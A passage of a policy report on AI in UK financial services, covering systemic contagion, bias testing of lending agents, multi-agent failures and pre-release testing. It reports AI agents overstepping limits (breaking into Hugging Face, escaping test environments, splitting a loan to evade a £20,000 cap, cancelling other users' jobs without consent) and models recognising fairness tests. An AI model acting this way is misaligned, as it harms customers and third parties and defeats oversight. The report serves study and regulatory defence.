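The experiment also tests only whether traders copy each other. Each trader received a separate hint, whereas ten funds that run one model on the same news all receive, in effect, the same hint. Their agents would sell together without observing each other, which wouldn't count as herding in the experiment. So the experiment is decent evidence against one way that AI could destabilise markets, but it provides little evidence about monoculture.

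### How trouble spreads between firms

Contagion occurs when one firm's problem causes another's. The Bank and the FCA run an Artificial Intelligence Consortium, whose members are mostly from banks, technology companies and universities, and which has been studying how AI might change contagion. The minutes of its June meeting (Artificial Intelligence Consortium, 2026) distinguish a fast form from a slow one. In the fast form, the effects of a supplier's outage spread across firms within minutes. In the slow form, related errors build up gradually at many firms and may become apparent only when someone compares the firms.

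The slow form is hard to see from inside one firm, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten lenders use a model that slightly overrates a certain type of borrower. Each lender expects 20 defaults a month and gets 24. If defaults are otherwise independent, each lender's monthly count has a standard deviation of about √20, or 4.5, so 24 is unremarkable. The problem shows up only when someone adds up the ten lenders' figures. Together they have 240 defaults when they expected 200. The standard deviation for the total is about √200, or 14, so the excess is nearly three standard deviations, which chance is unlikely to explain.

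According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members thought that speed, autonomy and common dependencies could cause related failures within and between firms, even where the underlying models differ. They were also concerned about suppliers that update their products at short notice, because one update can change the behaviour of many firms' systems at once. A similar problem occurred outside AI in 2024, when a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disrupted firms that used its software.

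A firm's safety controls can cause contagion too. One example in the February minutes is a kill switch that shuts off a misbehaving system but also delays payments across the financial system. A bank could test its switch and find that it works perfectly, yet not learn that other banks were depending on those payments.

Consortium members were reasoning about what could happen, without measurements. Some asked whether the risk is new, since markets have had automated trading for decades and simple trading programs can also all sell at once. Other members replied that AI adds scale and unpredictability, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the FPC, argued in November 2026 that handing decisions to an agent whose aims may differ from yours is an old problem in finance. Legal 500 reports that he stressed governance and accountability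 and did not call for new regulations.

### How much do UK firms share?

The Bank and FCA survey, published on 26 October 2026, is the best evidence on what UK firms have in common. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported and over half of the high-materiality ones. Firms' relationships with suppliers were also concentrated. Lewis Silkin report that the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of reported relationships for cloud and computing, and 54% for access to models.

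According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the top three providers in the 2024 survey had 73% of cloud relationships and 44% of model relationships, and third parties supplied a third of AI uses. All three figures have therefore risen, though some of the rise may come from changes in which firms replied and what the survey asked.

A bigger difficulty is that these figures count relationships, which is only a rough guide to how many firms would fail together. Suppose the three largest model suppliers divided their 54% equally. Two relationships picked at random would then both involve the same one of these suppliers about 10% of the time. If one supplier had 40% and the other two had 7% each, the figure would be about 17%. The total is 54% in both cases, and it doesn't show whether the firms use the same version of a model or use it for the same purpose. A regulator would need to know this to estimate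 the chance of a joint failure.

Sharing a supplier matters more when firms cannot switch quickly. Firms in the survey described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

UK firms also understand bought-in systems much less well than their own. For systems developed in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For the most important third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. This weakens company-led evaluation, but the weakness doesn't show in the number of tests. If ten lenders all accept the same assurance from the same supplier, they have only one check between them, and all ten are exposed to anything it missed.

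### The Bank of England's changing assessment

In April 2025, the FPC named four areas in which AI could threaten financial stability. Breeden listed them in her letter to MPs:

- banks and insurers making greater use of AI in their core financial decisions
- greater use of AI in financial markets
- operational problems at the companies that supply AI services
- changes in the threat of cyberattacks from outside

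A firm can test its own credit model, trading agent, backup for a supplier and defences against hackers. In each area, though, the FPC is concerned with what happens if many firms have the same weakness.

A year later, in April 2026, the FPC judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, such as generative AI or agents, in a way that would present systemic risk. This is the strongest evidence for the regulators' side, because a risk that hasn't yet emerged doesn't justify every precaution. But the FPC also expected the risk to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

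By July, the committee was more worried, mainly about cyberattacks. It saw "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The most capable models had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, took this to mean that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. Since many banks run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it against all of them.

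The July assessment also covered the risk of a sharp fall in the share prices of AI companies, which could reduce UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points. No test of an AI system could detect this risk, because it comes from how investors have paid for AI and would exist even if every model worked flawlessly.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November added that common technologies and suppliers were deepening connections across the financial system, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. The survey broadly supports this. According to Business Quarter, 46% of the firms that answered the full survey had agents that could act within defined limits, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Most of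 these agents presumably do routine work, but firms have already given them more freedom than the 2% figure for broad autonomy suggests.

### What only an authority can do

Someone who can see many firms can ask questions that no single firm can. In *Agents of change*, a speech in June 2026, Breeden argued that authorities can no longer ask only whether each firm uses its models well. They also need to know whether anyone can see and control what those models do across the system. They have three main ways of finding out.

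Regulators can run the same scenario across many firms. In an ordinary stress test, a bank works out how it would cope with a shock such as a deep recession. In a system-wide exercise, many firms work through the same shock over several rounds, and in later rounds they learn what the others did and respond to it. If ten funds all plan to sell the same bonds to the same few buyers, the exercise exposes the problem before a real crisis does. After its first system-wide exercise, the Bank of England began exploring changes to make the market for borrowing against UK government bonds more resilient. The second exercise, described in the Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, is examining private credit and other risky lending.

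Neither exercise focuses mainly on AI. MPs want stress tests that do, and the Bank says it is analysing scenarios for AI's development and adoption so that its wider stress tests, including system-wide ones, can account for them. It is also adding AI scenarios to tests of how the sector would handle cyberattacks and operational failures. Breeden thinks authorities should give more weight to the possibility that many firms will be disrupted at once. She also asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as in a programme Ukraine launched in 2022.

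An authority can also simulate a market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, started one such project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in June 2026. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) puts agents based on large language models into an artificial financial market as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare them with simpler agents that follow fixed rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, see whether they amplify a shock, and try ways of changing their behaviour. They could build public policy objectives into the agents' goals, or add a market-wide circuit breaker that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash.

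A simulation can approximate the ten-lender calculation using real models. Researchers can run the same crash twice, first with every agent using one model and then with a mixture, and measure the difference. No firm can run that test with its live competitors. However, the simulated agents may not resemble the real ones, whose instructions are commercial secrets and whose models change every few months. Project Logos is a proof of concept and was still under way in November, so it can't yet settle whether AI agents would make a crisis worse.

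The third option is to oversee the suppliers directly. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a company if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Breeden confirms in her letter that an AI supplier could be designated. The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee the services that designated companies provide to financial firms, under final rules they published in November 2024.

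The regime puts responsibility on the suppliers, where the shared risk lies. In the example, one examination of the model that all ten lenders use would be more useful than ten separate tests by the lenders. But by 1 April 2026, well over a year after the rules appeared, the Treasury had not designated any company, and its officials were still gathering evidence. MPs criticised the delay and asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms to avoid relying on a single supplier.

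Designation would probably help most with outages, which everyone notices. It is less clear whether designation would catch a model that stays online and makes the same small mistake at every lender. The supplier may not know how the loans turned out, but the lenders do, so regulators would still need data from them.

### Firms' tests as raw material

The best reply to the critics is that an authority can't calculate the chance of a joint failure without knowing how often each firm's system fails and when. In the ten-lender example, suppose each lender keeps a log for 1,000 days. If the models are unrelated, two or more lenders' systems will fail on about four of those days. If the lenders all use one model, all ten systems will fail together on about ten days. Anyone who compared the logs would see the difference. The simulations also need realistic agents, and firms know best how their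 own agents behave.

Company tests can also reduce systemic risk directly. If a supplier's testing halves the failure rate of a shared model, all the customers that use it will fail together half as often. A lender that tests whether it can operate without its main supplier is more likely to stay open when other lenders close.

One company's tests can't reveal a systemic risk, as the critics say, but they can still be useful if someone collects different companies' results in a comparable form. Voluntary schemes do this poorly. The FCA can ask participants in AI Live Testing for monitoring data, but the 14 firms use AI for such different purposes that it has few similar systems to compare.

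Making the tests compulsory wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If a law required all ten lenders to test their systems, the result would be ten accurate reports of a 1% failure rate. Duties to manage risks and keep records, such as those in the EU AI Act, have the same limitation if each firm examines only its own system. A binding duty helps with systemic risk when it requires firms to pass on information that an authority can combine.

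According to Legal 500, firms will have to tell the FCA about serious AI failures and near-misses under the rules that already cover major incidents. To help reveal a risk to the whole system, the reports would need to include the time of the failure, the supplier and the exact version of the model. They would still miss slow contagion, since a lender with 24 defaults instead of 20 has no incident to report. To find that, regulators would have to collect ordinary results from many lenders, including those that think nothing is wrong.

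## Can company-run testing find and correct bias?

A bank is more likely to find bias in its lending agent than systemic risk, because it makes the lending decisions itself and keeps records of them. But it first has to decide what counts as fair, and the usual measures of fairness can conflict.

### Three measures that can conflict

The simplest measure is the approval rate, the share of each group that gets a loan. Error rates measure how often the agent rejects people who would have repaid and how often it approves people who default. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. If 90% of men with a certain score repay, 90% of women with that score should too.

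In this invented example, the agent rates each applicant high or low, and the bank approves everyone rated high. In both groups, 90% of applicants rated high would repay, compared with 40% of those rated low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Applicants approved | 800 | 400 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
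| Share of creditworthy applicants rejected | 10% | 40% |
| Share of future defaulters approved | 40% | 10% |

The ratings are perfectly calibrated, so the bank can truthfully say that it treats equal risks equally. But it approves group A twice as often as group B, and rejects creditworthy people in group B at four times the rate in group A. To equalise approvals by lending more, it would have to approve 400 low-rated people in group B. About 240 of them would default, which would hurt them as well as the bank.

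A more accurate agent would make fewer mistakes, but some conflict would usually remain. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, v the share of approved applicants who repay, and m the share of creditworthy applicants the agent rejects. Counting up the approved applicants gives:

share of future defaulters approved = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For group A, this is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40%. If two groups have the same v and m but different r, the share of defaulters approved must also differ. Realistically, all three measures can match only if the groups repay at the same rate or the agent never makes a bad loan. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. Statistics can't settle that question, so in company-led evaluation the answer is left to the company.

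In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in 79,251 personal loans from a US online lending platform. They reasoned that if the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to every group would have earned about the same return. But loans to women earned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men, and loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform's model, which didn't use race or gender, apparently overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

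Comparing approval rates wouldn't have shown that women were paying too much for their level of risk. Adding race and gender to the model, which US law forbids lenders to do, would have corrected the calibration, but the researchers estimate that it would also have cut approvals for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their interest rates by 0.8 points.

### How many applicants does a test need?

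Suppose the agent approves 60% of one group and 55% of another, and the bank wants to know whether the gap is real. The usual approximation for the number of people it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (80% "power"). The test needs about 1,530 people in each group.

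If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, the bank needs about 30,600 applications to get 1,530 people from that group. Using everyone's data lowers the total to about 16,300, because the bank then knows the larger group's approval rate very precisely. A large bank might receive that many applications during a six-month trial, but a small lender probably wouldn't.

A pilot with 1,000 applicants would include about 50 people from the smaller group. It would have roughly an 11% chance of detecting the 5-point gap, and could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. If the bank then reported "no significant difference", that would be weak evidence that its agent was fair.

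Before release, the bank can get around this problem by copying an application, changing only the name, and seeing whether the decision changes. It can make as many of these matched pairs as it likes, and most recent research on language models uses them. But matched pairs can't detect every kind of bias. The cautious lender described earlier marks people down for a short credit history, which is the same in both copies of an application. That lender would pass a matched-pair test while still rejecting too many people from a group with short credit histories.

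### What recent tests of language models found

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, varying the credit score and whether the applicant was Black or White. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Telling it to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap by about 60%.

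That experiment gave the model each applicant's race, which a lender wouldn't normally do. When only the applicant's name hinted at race, the approval gap was 1.3 points, according to slides on the same research by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026). This is probably a better guide to what a bank would see, though a gap of that size would still affect many applicants at a large lender.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants, identical except for names that Americans associate with Black or White people. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to interview the applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points at large US employers. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most of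 the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the 5% level, about two of these would be false alarms even if the models were perfectly fair. After they corrected for this, no difference was statistically significant. The experiment couldn't rule out small effects on how the models rank loan applicants, and it used only 12 basic applications in each field.

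They also found that the models could detect when they were being tested. The models always ranked four copies of one application under different names as equal. When asked what such a request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A company that relied on this kind of test would find no bias in almost any modern model. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, the models gave that explanation only 2% of the time. The disguised tests didn't reveal any clear racial bias either.

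Details that seem irrelevant can change the result, however. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with hiring tests in which models showed little bias, then added realistic material, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt warned the models against bias. So an instruction like the one that worked for Bowen and colleagues might fail once a bank adds its own policies to the prompt.

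The researchers mostly tested models with short, artificial prompts, so the bank can't infer from their results whether its own agent is fair, or even which group it is likely to favour. To find out, the bank would need to test the agent as it will run, with the bank's own instructions and documents, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

A model can also give fair answers while keeping information about race that could affect them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, using 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper doesn't represent the Bank's views. Their main model, a small one from Google, treated Black and White applicants alike. But the researchers could measure a difference between the two groups inside the model, and by amplifying it and feeding it back in, they could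 reverse nearly all decisions of some types. An ordinary customer couldn't do that, but the researchers also produced bias by having another AI rewrite the prompt and by retraining a tiny part of the model. A bank that customises a fair model should therefore test it again afterwards.

Bad statistics can also make a fair model look biased. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) points out a mistake in its own earlier draft. The draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups with the gap between two runs of the same test, which it used as a measure of noise. The gap among six scores will usually be bigger than the gap between two, by a factor of about 2.25 here, even if the groups don't differ at all. The draft reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias, when nearly all of it came from the method.

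### When every part passes

A bank can test each part of a lending system without learning how the parts behave together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI lab, followed their proof about cautious lenders with a simulation. It contains 200 lending components, which are simple formulas rather than language models, and invented applicants from two equally creditworthy groups. As in the proof, one group has thin files, and every component makes the same decision for applicants with equal scores.

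Over 400 simulated steps, the components became more cautious in response to shared information about losses, and the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The size of that gap means little because the researchers chose how fast caution would grow. They kept the gap at about 5 points by monitoring approvals across the whole system and restricting some components when it widened, but the monitor had access to the true gap and could act on it immediately.

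This is a good argument against testing a system one part at a time, but not against testing by companies. If one bank owns all 200 components, it can add up its approvals, and it already knows which applicants have thin files. It should notice a 41-point gap even in a pilot of 1,000 people. It would need outside help only if the gap arose across several lenders.

Experiments with real language models have given less dramatic results. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) put models into teams of three to discuss credit risks and people's incomes. On most measures, the typical team showed slightly less gender bias than its members did individually. But bias rose in some teams, in extreme cases as much as tenfold. I would be wary of basing a safety margin on the tenfold figure, because a ratio can be very large when the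 original bias is close to zero, and the income tests used only 488 people.

The final decision can also hide unequal treatment earlier in the process. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes 24,000 simulated credit applications processed by a team of AI agents, including a credit analyst and a risk officer. Signs of a prestigious education changed applicants' scores even where approval rates barely moved, and hints about identity changed who received extra investigation. A bank that compared only approvals would miss customers who got their loan after more questions and a longer wait.

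### What the bank's records leave out

To compare groups, the bank has to know who belongs to them, and it may never have asked applicants their ethnicity. US lenders generally can't ask, except for mortgages, so Coots and colleagues used estimates of race based on names and addresses. Errors in such estimates tend to hide bias. If true approval rates are 60% and 50%, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other one, the measured rates will be 58% and 52%. The measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, and the bank needs nearly three times as many applicants to detect it.

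Suppliers can also withhold information. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited gave them its data but not its risk scores, so they had to build their own version of its model. A bank that buys a model can still test it from outside, as most of these researchers did, but it needs access to the model's internals to search for hidden signals like those Tripathy and Buckmann found.

Even perfect records wouldn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In the table above, the agent turns away 240 creditworthy people in group B. The bank never learns that they were creditworthy, so it can calculate the 90% repayment rate but not the 40% rejection rate among creditworthy applicants. It could estimate that rate by approving a small random sample of people it would normally reject, but some of them would default, and the bank would have knowingly lent to people it thought couldn't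 afford the loan.

Companies also have little reason to publish bad results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded reports on bias and six other social impacts of AI from 0 to 3 for detail. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Reporting on bias has become less detailed since the early 2020s, although it recovered somewhat in the last quarter studied. One developer told the researchers that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Like the White House scores, these grades measure only disclosure.

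### The case for leaving it to companies

The company is still the one that can fix the problem. If an outside auditor reports that a bank's agent rejects too many women, the bank can change the instructions, replace the model or send doubtful cases to a person, and then check whether the change worked. Access to the model can help a lot. Karvonen and Marks located the internal patterns associated with race and gender and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This reduced the gaps in their realistic hiring tests to below 2.5%, with only a small loss of general ability in most cases.

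Some companies look for bias voluntarily. Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) tested a model on 70 kinds of decision, including insurance, and the company published its test questions. Karvonen and Marks, one of whom works at Anthropic, later used that data to build their internal fix. Madigan and colleagues, most of whom work for a company owned by Visa, published results that would make a bank more hesitant to use teams of AI agents.

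The shift that Gao and colleagues found after 2023 also suggests that developers have reduced the older bias against Black applicants, probably by changing how they train models. But several models now favor Black applicants, so developers may have overcorrected. Jem Davis, the Bank of England's chief compliance officer, thinks firms probably can't eliminate bias but can manage it, according to City AM's *Bank of England*.

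### What would change if the tests were compulsory?

A legal duty could make careless lenders test their agents, and make all lenders disclose the results. It could also specify in advance which measure of bias to use. At present, a bank that fails a test of equal approval rates can report calibration instead. According to The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*, the FCA expects firms to test the real effects on consumers and to keep monitoring for bias. That expectation doesn't specify which kind of equality a bank should aim for. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU AI Act sets standards for the data behind high-risk systems.

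The law can also help with missing information by requiring suppliers to share what they know or by giving lenders a safe way to collect data on ethnicity. But it can also make the problem worse, as US restrictions on collecting such data show.

Other difficulties would affect a compulsory test just as much. A government auditor would have data on the same 50 people from the smaller group, wouldn't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and would face the same conflict between measures. The model might also detect the auditor's test as easily as the bank's.

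A regulator could get a larger sample, though, by combining data from several lenders that use the same model. Ten lenders with the same mix of applicants could reach the 16,300 applications in the earlier example by contributing about 1,630 each. The combined data would show whether the shared model tended to favour one group, but the average could still hide the effect of one bank's badly written instructions.

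## Can tests before release predict how AI agents will fail?

A bias test usually checks one decision at a time. An agent takes many steps to reach a decision and carry it out, so a bank can test each step and still not know how often the whole job goes wrong.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the lending agent takes 50 steps to process an application, such as reading documents, requesting a credit report and sending an offer. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is:

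0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About four applications in ten would contain at least one error. At 99.9% reliability per step, only about one in twenty would. This small improvement at each step therefore cuts the number of faulty applications by a factor of eight.

Real errors aren't independent. Suppose the agent gets every step wrong on the 1% of applications with badly scanned documents and makes no other errors. It is still right 99% of the time at each step, but 99% of applications now go through without an error. At the other extreme, if no application contains more than one error, half of them contain one. So an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step could complete anywhere from 50% to 99% of applications without an error. The figure can be below 50% if the bank tested each step separately with correct inputs, because in a real run the agent may work from its own earlier mistake. If it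 misreads the applicant's income at step 3, it will check affordability against the wrong figure at step 20.

But agents can catch their own mistakes. If this agent fixes 80% of them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of applications are correct.

The bank therefore has to test complete runs, and it needs many of them to rule out rare failures. Even 3,000 runs without a serious failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate of serious failures is below about 1 in 1,000.

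### What changes when a system can act

The damage an AI agent could do depends on its tools and permissions as well as its accuracy, so an accuracy test measures only part of the risk. A chatbot that quotes the wrong interest rate misinforms a customer, who may notice the mistake, but an agent connected to the payment system can send money in error.

The agent also chooses how to reach the goal it is given. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* separates goal autonomy, which stays with the human, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The bank might set the goal of processing every application within a day, and the agent would decide how to do it, perhaps with help from other agents. A tester can list the results the bank wants, but not every method the agent might use to achieve them.

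Tests that check only an agent's final result can miss mistakes in how it got there. An agent might approve the right loan but open another customer's file in the process, and a tester who saw only the application and the decision would pass it. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, recommend that financial firms also examine the trace, the record of which tools the agent used and how, though the supplier may hold that record if the firm bought the agent.

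Suppliers also replace models after the bank has tested them. A new version can score higher on standard tests but use tools less reliably or refuse different requests. Payzun and colleagues would rerun the known failures and the riskiest cases after every such change. The FCA's October examples of good practice include managing suppliers closely enough to plan for model updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

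### A team of agents can be less safe than one

Firms sometimes divide a job among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both goals. The experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed. The researchers compared a single agent with a manager agent that split the work among eight coding agents, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

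The team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's when the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. So a bank can't infer how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on a different job.

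Agents in a team tended to stick to their own part of the job. They were less likely to run the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours statistically, 84% of the gap in the sepsis task disappeared. This is decent evidence for what they call diffusion of responsibility, though the link was much weaker in the news task. Another AI model labelled the behaviours. It had to support its labels with quotations, but it had been told how each run turned out, which may have influenced its labels.

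Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did giving the agents a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. The study tested only Anthropic's models and used impossible goals. But a bank that wants fast approvals, low costs and few bad loans also gives its agents conflicting goals.

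### Agents that work for different people

The lending agent may also have to deal with agents that belong to customers or other firms. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of agents with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models in each setting. In the groups, each agent served a different user, and the users competed for something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's appointments or a shared food order.

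Groups of agents did worse than a single coordinator in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, groups running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator. Agents in larger groups were also less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did anything in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen.

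Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a test that measured only the total result would have favoured the agents that overrode other people.

In the food orders and group bookings, one user made a special request, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the groups did. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view in only 47% to 67% of runs when it placed the order. Each agent could have handled the job alone, so testing them separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

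The researchers then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they repeated Opus 5's failed runs, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% without it. Written house rules helped less. In the clinic, though, better instructions alone raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A firm probably has to find out how its agents fail before it can choose the right remedy.

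Both studies are laboratory tests, and they found serious failures without harming anyone. A bank could run similar tests on its own agents and a few popular assistants, but not on every agent a customer might use. Testing groups of agents also takes a lot of computation. A single pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 teams processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to create competition, the results don't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

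### When the test itself does the damage

Several agent incidents in 2026 happened during testing. In the Hugging Face case described earlier, OpenAI's agents broke into another company while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Anthropic has disclosed two incidents of unauthorised activity, and Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment. Irregular, an outside testing company, was evaluating the agents in several cases.

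TechRadar also lists an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website in June 2026. The agent accessed private data, but the Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*).

A stricter test before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. An earlier test, cut off from the internet, might have shown that the agents would go beyond their task, but only if they had a realistic way to do so. Better barriers around the test and closer monitoring would have been more useful. The same applies to a bank that gives a trial agent working payment credentials, because that agent can do harm before release.

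Tests can still reveal a general tendency. OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority more often than earlier models, and the company shelved it. Such a test can show that an agent isn't ready for release, though it can't predict which system the agent will misuse or when.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran studied could usually tell when a request was a fairness test, although disguising the test didn't reveal any clear racial bias. An agent could recognise a test from similar clues, such as invented customers or a payment system that never moves any money. If it is then more careful about asking permission, the bank will overestimate how careful it is with real customers. Realistic records make a test harder to recognise, but the agent may still recognise it.

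### Limits, monitoring and staged release

Tests will miss some failures, so most proposed remedies try to reduce the harm those failures cause. One remedy is a technical limit, a control outside the model that blocks an action whatever the agent decides. The lending agent that split a £35,000 request into two loans of £17,500 got around a limit of £20,000 per application. A limit on total lending to each customer would have stopped it, but the bank would have had to foresee loan splitting. The bank can also cap the agent's total lending per day, which would contain losses from failures that nobody predicted. Tighter limits send more cases to staff, so customers wait longer and the agent saves less money.

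Monitoring can catch errors that the limits on the agent don't prevent. Suppose the agent handles 200 applications a day, and a supplier's update makes it mishandle 1% of them. Staff who check a random 5% of decisions will review 10 a day and find an error about every ten days. By then, the agent will have mishandled about 20 applications. So the bank would need automatic checks that can pause the agent, as well as people who review its work later.

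In a staged release, the bank starts with a few customers and expands if the results are good. At 20 applications a day, staff could check every decision. They would find the first bad decision after about five days, probably before the agent made another. But ruling out rare failures this way is slow. At that pace, 3,000 clean runs would take 150 days, and the supplier might change the model before the bank finished.

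Practitioners share some of these doubts. In April 2026, the FCA and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, held a workshop with more than 30 leaders, mostly from large financial firms. Goel reports in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* that participants in an anonymous poll chose failures visible only in live, interconnected settings as the most underestimated risk. They also thought one of the hardest questions to answer credibly was whether monitoring can catch harmful failures in time. These are opinions from a small group, but many of its members deploy or govern AI systems.

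### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the lending agent tries to issue a second loan and a limit blocks it, no customer suffers, and the bank may conclude that its controls work. If the same thing happens at ten banks using the same model, the model probably has a fault that the supplier should fix, but nobody will know unless the banks share what happened.

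Firms have an obvious reason to keep quiet about incidents. In *The biggest obstacle to safer AI is embarrassment*, Russell (2026) uses aviation to show the value of sharing reports of near misses. Participants in the Turing workshop also wanted firms to share information about incidents more systematically.

Firms will have to report serious AI failures and near misses to the FCA. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in an October 2026 speech that near-miss reporting for agents was a regulatory priority and was becoming "a national security priority". A week earlier, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had announced plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including measures on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Many details of the government's plans are still unsettled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces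 Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

It will be difficult to define which events firms should report. A tightly limited agent might run into its limits hundreds of times a day, and regulators couldn't learn much from a report on each one. If firms report only the events that nearly caused a disaster, regulators will miss the small repeated failures that reveal a fault in a shared model.

### Which of the FCA's statements on agents bind firms?

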